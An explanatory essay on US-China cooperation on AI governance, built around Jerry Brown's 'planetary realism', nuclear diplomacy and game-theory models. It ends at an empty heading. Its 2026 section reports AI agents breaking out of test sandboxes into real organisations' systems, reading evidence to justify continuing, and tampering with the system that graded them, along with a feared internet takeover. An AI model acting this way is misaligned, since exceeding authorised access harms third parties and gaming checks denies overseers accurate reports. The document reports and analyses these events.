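# International cooperation on AI governance and Jerry Brown's calls for it

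## What international cooperation on AI means and why leaders are discussing it

International cooperation on AI governance is the effort of governments, sometimes together with companies and scientists, to manage dangers from artificial intelligence that no country can manage alone. It ranges from private conversations between experts to treaties that carry legal duties. Most of the discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, so an arrangement that excludes either country would miss much of frontier AI development. The two countries are rivals, but Jerry Brown, a former governor of California who later became executive chair of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that rival powers must cooperate on shared dangers. AI has become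 a difficult test of that view.

At the end of 2026, a frontier model can work as an agent. Given a goal and access to a computer, it writes and runs programs, examines the results and goes on to the next step without waiting for a person. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the major AI companies. He described similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Agents can also work on one task for a long time. In a set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated this year, single runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Since AI research consists largely of writing and running software, models now help to build their own successors, a loop that researchers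 call recursive self-improvement.

The dangers of such systems cross borders in three main ways. One is misuse, because a person in one country can use a model that runs in a second country to harm people in a third. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Such a report can count only what the company caught on its own service.

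Accidents and loss of control form another group of risks, in which nobody intends the harm. A system pursues its task past the limits its developers had in mind or, in the extreme case, people can no longer correct it or shut it down. An agent with an internet connection can do its first damage anywhere. Some researchers and companies regard the extreme case as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

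Leaders are also discussing the military use of AI. When armed forces rely on AI to interpret warnings or choose targets, errors can harm other countries, and a state that fears falling behind may field a system before testing it properly. Fast software also gives leaders less time to question the information they receive. Much of the diplomacy in this area therefore concerns human control, the requirement that a person rather than a machine make certain decisions, above all whether to use nuclear weapons.

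Rival governments share only some interests in AI governance. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything if a terrorist group builds a biological weapon. But both may think they gain from better military AI, which makes it harder for them to agree on limits in that area.

### Forms of cooperation

States have long worked together to manage dangerous technologies. They use the following instruments, ordered roughly from least to most demanding of the parties.

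1. Expert talks. At the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons in private. Talks between experts or former officials of rival countries who do not speak for their governments go by the name of track two dialogue.
2. Declarations. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a statement of common principles that created no treaty obligations.
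3. Incident channels. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, so that their leaders could clear up a misunderstanding before anyone acted on it.
4. Shared standards and testing. Through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, governments agree on minimum standards for aircraft and crews, and on that basis one country accepts another's certificate that an aeroplane is fit to fly.
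5. Treaties. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
6. Treaties with inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last stockpile that any member had declared.

Unlike a declaration, a treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The hotline is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the chance of misreading a rival without limiting anyone's forces. An AI incident channel would be an agreed line for governments to tell each other quickly about a dangerous AI event.

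The list is ordered by how much freedom states give up, which is a poor guide to how much good an arrangement does. A hotline that someone answers in a crisis may prevent more harm than a treaty that one party ignores. Some treaties also don't need inspectors. The parties to the 1963 test ban could monitor each other from their own territory because nuclear explosions in the open air can be detected from far away. They left underground tests out of the ban, largely because they could not agree on inspections. AI looks more like the underground case, since satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. This is why so much of the debate about an AI treaty is about inspection methods.

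### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Announcements about AI cooperation tend to sound alike, and it is hard to tell from a document's name how binding it is. The differences lie in what the parties promise, who is bound, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

International cooperation on AI depends first on how governments word their promises. A pledge to develop AI responsibly is almost impossible to break, since nobody can say what would count as breaking it. Outsiders can tell whether a government has kept a narrower pledge, such as one to notify other governments within a day when a model gains unauthorised access to outside systems.

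Who signs an agreement matters more for AI than for many other subjects because so few actors build frontier models. An agreement with a hundred signatories does little to restrain AI if the states where the leading companies work have not signed. It also matters whether the signatories are governments or companies, since a company can promise to test its own models but cannot make commitments about a country's armed forces.

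Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. It can rely on the other party's own reports, access for outside evaluators, or inspectors with a right of entry. Self-reporting costs the least, but it fails when a party has something to hide.

A party that breaches an arrangement may face a fine, a trade sanction, or public exposure, or the other parties may gain the right to stop complying. Often there is no consequence. An arrangement without penalties can still be useful, since states and companies keep many promises to protect their reputations, but reputation is a weak restraint on a party that believes it is racing for world leadership.

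### How AI safety reached heads of government in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the case for cooperation rested mostly on forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June Anthropic proposed that the top AI companies work out a coordinated way to pause development, while its rival OpenAI argued for a different approach. In a series of incidents that followed, models entered real computer systems during tests.

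OpenAI disclosed the first of these incidents on July 21. Several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that in a separate case Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security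 efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic's view of how worrying these events were changed within weeks. In July the company considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the term for whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts had confirmed a fourth incident, from January. The company now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

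The evidence for this is fairly good for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when it saw unambiguous proof. In a simulated replica of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

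Anthropic found no attempt by the models in its four incidents to hide what they had done, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It thinks such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and further safeguards are in place. But its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Perhaps the most important detail for international cooperation is that, by the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If the victim had been a foreign hospital or power company, its government would have learned of the intrusion only because an American company chose to search its records and disclose what it found.

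By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition named "Pacing the Frontier," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They want the means of slowing down to exist before anyone needs them, but do not ask for an immediate halt.

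The argument reached presidents and prime ministers through Amodei's essay, published on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei was concerned that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited the OpenAI incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this forecast is one executive's judgement. Amodei had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much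 about the dangers of strong ones. He thought current models would give researchers something to study if they had an extra year or two.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. The plan would slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

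Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared Amodei's concerns. Others distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

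Sacks is right that a single company needs no permission to delay its own model. His argument is weaker for several companies acting together, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Amodei had noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The suspicion that Anthropic is acting in its own interest is a good reason not to let it set the pace for everyone. But it does little to discredit the incident reports, since the companies had strong commercial reasons to keep those events quiet.

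Trump responded the day after the essay appeared. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces," according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails," but mainly argued that the United States led China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that hasty regulation by Congress would lose the race to China. A day later, Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Johnson's argument is against slowing down alone, and it leaves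 open whether the United States should slow down if China verifiably did the same.

In place of oversight, Trump offered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It settles little on the four questions. According to Basu, the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing" in the one-page text. No government is a party, and the accord binds the six American companies only in the sense that Trump called it "morally binding." Outside evaluators and independent board members are to check compliance. Basu mentions no penalty for breaches, only a vague reference to future laws or regulations.

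The administration sent mixed signals to China. Around a state visit by President Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps to establish an incident reporting hotline with Beijing, which Amodei welcomed. On October 2, Malaysia's The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), whose headline contrasted that refusal with the progress at the summit. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, which may be why Trump could accept one in the same month he dismissed a slowdown.

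## Jerry Brown's argument for cooperation between rival powers

Jerry Brown has argued for years that some dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, threaten every great power at once, so no country can make itself safe by defeating the others. He concludes that rivals have to work together on those dangers while they continue to compete over everything else. This is close to the reverse of Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins." Brown developed his argument without AI in mind, and AI remains a small part of what he says. But people who want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on frontier models reason in much the same way, and their arguments often have the same weaknesses.

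### From the governor's office to the Bulletin

Brown grew up in San Francisco and entered a Jesuit seminary before he turned to politics. He was elected to the board of Los Angeles's community colleges in 1969, became California's secretary of state, and then served as governor from 1975 to 1983. After three failed runs for president, he served as mayor of Oakland and state attorney general, then as governor again from 2011 to 2019. By 2025, he chaired the California-China Climate Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Deep Transformation podcast episode *Governor Jerry Brown on Life, Power, and the Future of Humanity*.

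Brown's concern with nuclear weapons dates from his first period as governor. The University of California then managed the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American warheads, and Brown had a vote on its governing board. He recalled in *The State of the World, Ep. 5* (2024) that he voted to separate the university from the laboratories and lost. Some of the laboratory money went "as kind of a consolation prize" to a peace institute, now the university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation.

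In Washington in January 2019, weeks after leaving office, Brown started his work with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945, and its Doomsday Clock shows how close they and their successors think humanity is to destroying itself. A year later, The Nation's *Stumbling Toward Doomsday* quoted Brown's view that "rivalry and hostility among the superpowers increases the likelihood of nuclear blunder."

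Brown calls his position planetary realism. In *The Origins Of 'Planetary Realism' And 'Whole Earth' Thinking*, he discusses where the idea came from with Stewart Brand, who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a central text of the 1970s environmental movement. The Berggruen Institute (2021), the think tank behind the magazine that ran their conversation, put the idea in practical terms by calling for a "partnership of rivals" between the United States and China on climate and pandemics, despite their conflicts in other areas. Technology was the first such area it listed. Applying planetary realism to AI therefore means that the rivals would have to cooperate on at least part of something the institute had listed as a source of conflict.

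Brown made his case most fully in "Washington's Crackpot Realism," a March 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books that reviewed six works on China. The title borrows the sociologist C. Wright Mills's phrase for leaders who make reckless decisions while believing themselves exceptionally rational. Brown thought the description fitted much of official Washington. As an alternative he proposed planetary realism, which meant facing the dangers of carbon emissions, nuclear weapons, viruses and "new disruptive technologies."

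### What Brown has said about AI

That last phrase could include AI, but Brown did not name it. He did in the podcast about the peace institute, which he recorded on January 9, 2024. His list of catastrophes that matter more than day-to-day politics included nuclear war, climate disruption, a deep global recession and the possibility that rogue actors unleash plagues with organisms "synthesized in a laboratory with the help of artificial intelligence." He wanted the American president to talk with Xi Jinping "dozens of times" instead of a handful, and the two governments to start with specific irritants such as tariffs, investment restrictions and visas. He called this confidence-building, in a looser sense than the hotlines and advance notices that arms controllers usually mean. He made no request about AI in particular.

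On October 2, 2024, Brown discussed nuclear weapons with Alexandra Bell, then a State Department official, and John Scott, who leads a weapons design division at Los Alamos. In that discussion, *Stepping Back from the Nuclear Brink*, Bell brought up AI, citing a political declaration on its military use that almost 60 countries had signed. Brown spoke more generally of humanity's growing power to destroy, "whether it's in nuclear or other technologies," and said that wisdom had not grown with it. In August 2025, he discussed growing dangers on Deep Transformation, whose topic list puts AI after nuclear weapons, biology and climate. Later that year, in *The threat of nuclear war never went away*, Brown and Bell asked the leaders of nuclear-armed states for "fearless diplomacy" and asked the public to press them for it. That article does not mention AI.

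Brown does not propose an AI treaty, a pause or limits on frontier models in any of these statements. His one specific worry is about biological weapons, where American and Chinese interests overlap more than almost anywhere else in AI. The statements do not amount to a worked-out position on AI, and it is mostly other people who have applied his argument to the technology more broadly.

### Dangers that one country cannot remove

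Brown does not set out his argument step by step, but it has roughly this form:

1. Some dangers threaten every state, including the strongest.
2. No state can remove these dangers alone.
3. Rivalry between great powers makes them worse.
4. Rivals have cooperated on such dangers before.
5. Rivals must therefore cooperate on them while competing elsewhere.

The case for the first claim is strongest for nuclear war. Brown ranks a nuclear blunder as the greatest danger because it could happen on any day and kill billions of people through nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. Nuclear winter would also harm the country that fired first.

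Elbridge Colby, who helped write the 2018 US National Defense Strategy, starts from a different danger, that China could dominate Asia. Brown reviewed his book *The Strategy of Denial* in The New York Review of Books. In Brown's summary, Colby puts Asia ahead of every other region because it produces about two-fifths of the world's economic output. If China dominated the region, it would have strong reasons to exclude the United States and could then threaten Americans' freedom, prosperity and physical security. Colby therefore wants to tie the American military so closely to those of Japan, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and Taiwan that China could not attack Taiwan without fighting all of them. He accepts that such a war could involve limited use of nuclear weapons, but he thinks American retaliatory power would stop China from escalating further. As a last resort, he would consider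 helping allies acquire their own nuclear weapons.

Colby and Brown can agree on every fact about nuclear winter and still disagree, because Colby's priority is preventing Chinese domination of Asia. China doesn't share that goal, and Colby will accept some risk of nuclear war to achieve it.

Brown replies that Colby is far too confident about keeping a war limited. In the last days of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because of faulty intelligence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did not know that Soviet missiles on the island already had their nuclear warheads. A plan for limited nuclear war can work only if leaders know what is happening and read each other's intentions correctly under extreme pressure, and the record gives little reason to expect that. This seems right, but Brown has less to offer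 on Colby's original question of what would deter China from invading Taiwan. He says he can't imagine China ever accepting defeat there, and he recommends "a decent modus vivendi." Colby could answer that a modus vivendi lasts only as long as both sides would lose by breaking it.

The dispute has since moved from book reviews into government. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies Colby as the under secretary of war for policy. In that office, he has said the United States will focus on limited nuclear options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation."

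For AI, the first claim is true of some dangers and false of others. No government gains when a terrorist builds a pathogen or a developer loses control of a model, but a better system for finding submarines endangers one side and helps the other. Brown's hosts on the podcast Deep Transformation summarised his view as "shared vulnerability needs to give rise to shared interest." The word "needs" matters because two countries can be equally exposed to a danger and still disagree about how likely it is or who should bear the burden of reducing it.

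The claim that no state can remove the danger alone is also stronger for nuclear weapons than for AI. The obvious unilateral solution to nuclear weapons is missile defence, and Trump has promised a national system called the Golden Dome. Brown and Bell think a reliable system is unlikely, and point out that an adversary could respond by building more missiles or missiles that evade it. One country can do more about AI because so much frontier development happens in the United States. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved American companies' models, and Congress could have required better isolation of such tests without China's agreement. Domestic law could address a good part of the present risk, but it could not bind Chinese developers or stop people abroad from running a model that its maker has released for download.

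### Whether rivalry makes the danger worse

Brown's favourite example of rivalry running out of control is the First World War. He relies on the historian Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*, which describes how each European power reacted to the others' last move until they were in a war none of them had planned. In the discussion with Bell and Scott, Brown applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence. He granted that deterrence may have prevented a nuclear war, though he thought it might also be "more of an illusion." But he thought it encourages a slow build-up, because each power treats the others' new weapons as a reason to build its own.

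Scott added that with three large nuclear powers, each will tend to have fewer weapons than the other two combined. Let A, B and C be their arsenals. If the first power insists on matching the other two combined, then A ≥ B + C. If the second insists on the same, then B ≥ A + C. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2C, so both can get what they want only if the third power has no weapons. Brown said that a policy of keeping as many weapons as China and Russia have would produce an endless race.

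Bell answered that the United States needs only enough surviving weapons to make an attack pointless, not enough to match them, and that this number doesn't double when a second rival appears. This weakens Brown's claim that deterrence feeds escalation, at least for a government that can resist political pressure to have the most weapons. It is unclear whether AI has a similar level that counts as enough. A country with 500 warheads can deter one with 5,000, but nobody knows whether the second-best AI system offers any protection against the best. If it doesn't, an AI race would be harder to leave than a nuclear one.

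Events in 2026 fit Brown's account fairly well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. According to Perry World House, nuclear-armed states are responding to the growing danger with more deterrence, and France plans a larger arsenal. But Russia invaded Ukraine and China expanded its forces while arms control was still in place, and a defender of Colby would say this left other states little choice but to arm. Both explanations predict the build-up, so it can't by itself show which is correct.

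Brown went further in the October 2024 discussion, saying that an arms race "ends in only one of two ways," an understanding or a war. This is too strong, because an arms race can also end with one side winning. The largest arms race in history ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Trump expects the AI race to have a winner too. Brown's best reply would be that nobody could count on the Soviet collapse being peaceful, and that a country can win the race for the most capable AI and still be unable to control it. But that reply depends on how likely loss of control is, which we can't estimate from Brown's nuclear examples.

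### The record of cooperation

To show that adversaries can work together, Brown and Bell cite the fall in the world's nuclear arsenals from nearly 70,000 weapons during the Cold War to an estimated 13,000. They credit sustained dialogue and political will "underpinned by vigorous monitoring," along with public pressure, including from mothers who opposed atmospheric tests and the millions who marched for a nuclear freeze.

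The drop is real and very large, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of it came after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to end the Cold War. The cuts may show that countries disarm once they stop being serious rivals, which would be little help to anyone dealing with Washington and Beijing today. The worst years of the Cold War offer better evidence for Brown. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on strategic weapons while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Those agreements were modest and left both arsenals free to grow in other ways.

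Brown's examples from US-China relations have aged less well. In The New York Review of Books, he cited the two countries' joint pledge on emissions at the Glasgow climate summit in late 2021, although he noted that it was loose. In August 2022, five months after the essay, China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Climate was supposed to be the easiest subject for cooperation, but the talks still became leverage in an unrelated dispute. They resumed that November.

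Brown told Bell and Scott that nuclear policy is "hostage to conventional rivalry," with Ukraine, the Middle East and the South China Sea all making nuclear talks harder. He was also sceptical of declarations. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly stated for the first time that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine the next month, which according to Bell derailed the process the five had begun. Brown said of the statement, "Yeah, they said that, but I don't think they believed it." Bell was more hopeful because experts from the five governments had kept meeting and had spent whole days questioning each other about their nuclear forces.

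### Cooperating while competing

Colby is easier for Brown to argue against because his strategy leaves out cooperation almost completely. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council when Brown was writing, makes cooperation part of his strategy. His book *The Long Game* uses Communist Party documents to argue that China has spent decades pursuing a plan to displace American power. CFR's *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* identifies 1989, 2008 and 2016 as the most important years in this account. Doshi argues that China's leaders became bolder as they came to see the United States as weaker. He wants Washington to obstruct China's efforts to build its own order and strengthen the American one, while still cooperating on "transnational challenges" such as nuclear proliferation and climate change.

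Doshi thus reaches something close to Brown's conclusion from opposite premises. In The New York Review of Books, Brown objected that Doshi never explains how cooperation could survive the hostility and mistrust that the rest of his strategy would create. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Brown, who wants competition too and calls it inevitable.

The most detailed answer in the essay comes from Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, whose book *The Avoidable War* Brown admired. Rudd proposes that the two governments first agree on procedures for handling each other's red lines, so that neither crosses one by accident. They would then identify areas where they can compete as hard as they like without violence, and others, such as climate change, where they would cooperate. Both deterrence and verification would remain. An AI version might put rules for military systems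 in the first group, commercial models in the second and biological misuse in the third. Separating them would be difficult because a single frontier model can belong to all three groups.

One later event supports Doshi against Brown. In November 2024, after four years of intense competition over chips and Taiwan, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. It was hard to get because Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Hostility evidently didn't rule out an agreement. But neither country had to give up anything it wanted, so we can't infer from the statement whether they could agree on something that required a major sacrifice.

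Researchers at Perry World House think cooperation might be more promising where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on either subject alone. They think rebuilding the old treaties is unlikely to work with three nuclear powers of comparable rank, and they are looking for smaller measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. Their hope is narrower than Brown's and probably more realistic.

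Brown's position is also a political liability at home. In April 2022 China's state broadcaster, CGTN, ran a digest of his essay. The digest, *Why Washington's crackpot realism is bound to crack* (2022), complained that influential people in Washington consider China a foe. Beijing's approval doesn't make Brown's argument wrong, and in the same essay he also wrote about Chinese agents who threaten emigrants and students abroad, and said it would be foolish to play down the military danger from China. But American politicians who favour cooperation have to expect that kind of endorsement, and their opponents will use it against them.

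### The Doomsday Clock and its 2026 statement

Brown is the Bulletin's best-known spokesman, but its Science and Security Board, not Brown, sets the Doomsday Clock (Starkey, 2026, *Doomsday Clock Moves Closer to Midnight as Global Existential Threats Worsen*). The board is a group of experts who consult the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. On January 27, 2026, they moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

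*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement accompanying the move, links nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI to a common cause, the growing aggression and nationalism of Russia, China, the United States and other major countries. The board writes that a "winner-takes-all great power competition" is undermining the cooperation needed to reduce all of these risks. The physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, told CBS News (2026) that the end of New START would leave nothing to prevent "a runaway nuclear arms race" for the first time in over half a century.

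This extends Brown's third claim, that rivalry makes shared dangers worse, to AI. But rivalry between countries only partly explains the danger from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are also racing each other, and they would still be doing so if the United States and China were on good terms.

The board's requests on AI are modest and do not include a halt to frontier development. It asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, especially in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It also asks governments to cooperate to reduce the risk of someone using AI to create a biological threat. The statement's section on disruptive technologies opens with the rapid growth of investment in AI and doubts about the accuracy of language models, including their tendency to "hallucinate," or make things up. By the autumn, models had broken into real computer systems,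 and inaccuracy was no longer the first AI problem that heads of government heard about.

The clock has obvious problems as a measure of danger. The board publishes its reasons but no formula for converting them into seconds, so two people who accept the whole statement could set the clock differently. No one can tell how much of the four-second move in 2026 was due to AI. The clock also failed to register the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, which ended before anyone could have moved it.

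The clock's scale is another difficulty, because the closer the hands come to midnight, the less room the board has to signal that things have become much worse. The clock was at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, and the Bulletin has recently switched from counting minutes to counting seconds, as the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) notes. Benjamin and Davies (2025), who share the Bulletin's fears, called the one-second move of January 2025 "strange and misleading" beside a statement full of dire warnings in *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting*. An essay on the same theme at ZNetwork insists that nuclear war, for which the atomic scientists invented the clock, is still the greatest danger it represents, even though it now covers several others.

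Bell, who became the Bulletin's president after leaving the State Department, told UChicago News (2026) that the clock is "really a metaphor" and a call to action. Brown defended it similarly in 2020, telling people who said the clock wasn't serious that the moment was serious and asking, "how else can we tell people where we're at?" (Common Dreams, 2020). That is a reasonable defence of the clock as publicity, but it also means that "85 seconds" is not evidence that the danger from AI has reached a particular level.

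### California's climate diplomacy with China

Brown has tried to practise the cooperation he recommends. He travelled to China in 2013 and later signed a climate agreement with the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency. It was the agency's first such agreement with an American state. California shared its experience of running a carbon market, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. In 2015 Brown helped found a coalition of states, provinces and cities that promised deep cuts in emissions by 2050, and some Chinese local governments joined.

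While Trump was still deciding whether to leave the Paris climate accord, KCRW's *Jerry Brown* noted that Brown was preparing to take his own climate agenda to China. In June 2017, days after Trump announced the withdrawal, Xi Jinping received Brown in Beijing, and California signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. The Berggruen Institute cites California's cooperation in those years as an example of how "subnational networks of the willing" can act when a national government won't. After leaving office, Brown maintained the connection through the institute at Berkeley, which works with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

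The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so none of this bound China or California in international law. Even practical arrangements can be challenged in court. In 2019 the Trump administration sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, and lost in federal court the following year. The effect on emissions is hard to find. Californian advice may have contributed to the national carbon market China opened in 2021, but China's emissions kept rising for years after Brown's first visit, and industrial policy did much more to expand Chinese solar power than cooperation with California did. Brown himself seems to have felt that speeches could achieve only so much. In 2017 he spent nearly two weeks in Europe, going from the Vatican to the UN climate conference in Bonn, and left saying he had talked enough and wanted to "get something done," according to CalMatters' *Leaving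 Europe, Brown says he's talked enough, wants to 'get something done'*.

Brown did keep Chinese and American officials working together on climate during years when the White House had no interest in it. A governor or former governor could probably do the same for AI by hosting track two dialogue. Going beyond talk would be harder than it was for climate. Any cut in California's emissions helps a little whatever China does, but one careless developer can cause an AI disaster even if all the others are careful. Emissions are also easier to check than AI development, since outsiders can estimate them from a country's fuel use. And Brown could share everything California knew about carbon markets without making the United States less secure, but detailed advice on testing frontier models might reveal how to build them. Federal officials who restrict the sale of advanced chips to China would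 be unlikely to let a state give that advice.

In one respect, California has more power over AI than it ever had over the climate. It produces only about 1 percent of the world's carbon emissions, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A California law can therefore change how companies develop much of the world's frontier AI, unless Congress overrides it. But the state cannot bind the Pentagon or make Beijing a promise that binds the next president.

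That would require national governments to act. Terry Tamminen, who ran California's environmental agency under Arnold Schwarzenegger, also draws lessons for AI from climate. In *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (2026), he calls for a convention under the United Nations. The climate precedent is useful but also discouraging, because almost every country, including the United States and China, joined the UN climate convention of 1992, and the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

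## Whether rivals in a race have reason to restrain themselves

Emissions kept rising after the climate convention partly because each country keeps the full benefit of the fuel it burns but shares the damage with everyone else. If AI works the same way, each great power will do better by racing, even if Brown is right that they face a common danger. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the national-security forum Just Security, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their argument doesn't require leaders to become wiser, as Brown wants, because they think a purely selfish government should arrive at the same policy.

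*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), a companion article published a day later, argues that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The first argument relies on the second, since a country can hardly match its rival's restraint if it can't see that restraint.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Pessimists about AI usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder gains 1 while its rival loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whether its rival is unarmed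 (1 rather than 0) or armed (−1 rather than −2). So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026) of the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

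Others, including Boris Babic and Brian Wong in Fortune (2026), think a stag hunt is the better comparison. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if the other will and the rabbit if the other won't. For Babic and Wong, part of the "stag" is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so either is stable once both countries have reached it.

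In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of their work, philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium argue that racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not always the dominant strategy, and that under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest. They treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

### A worked example

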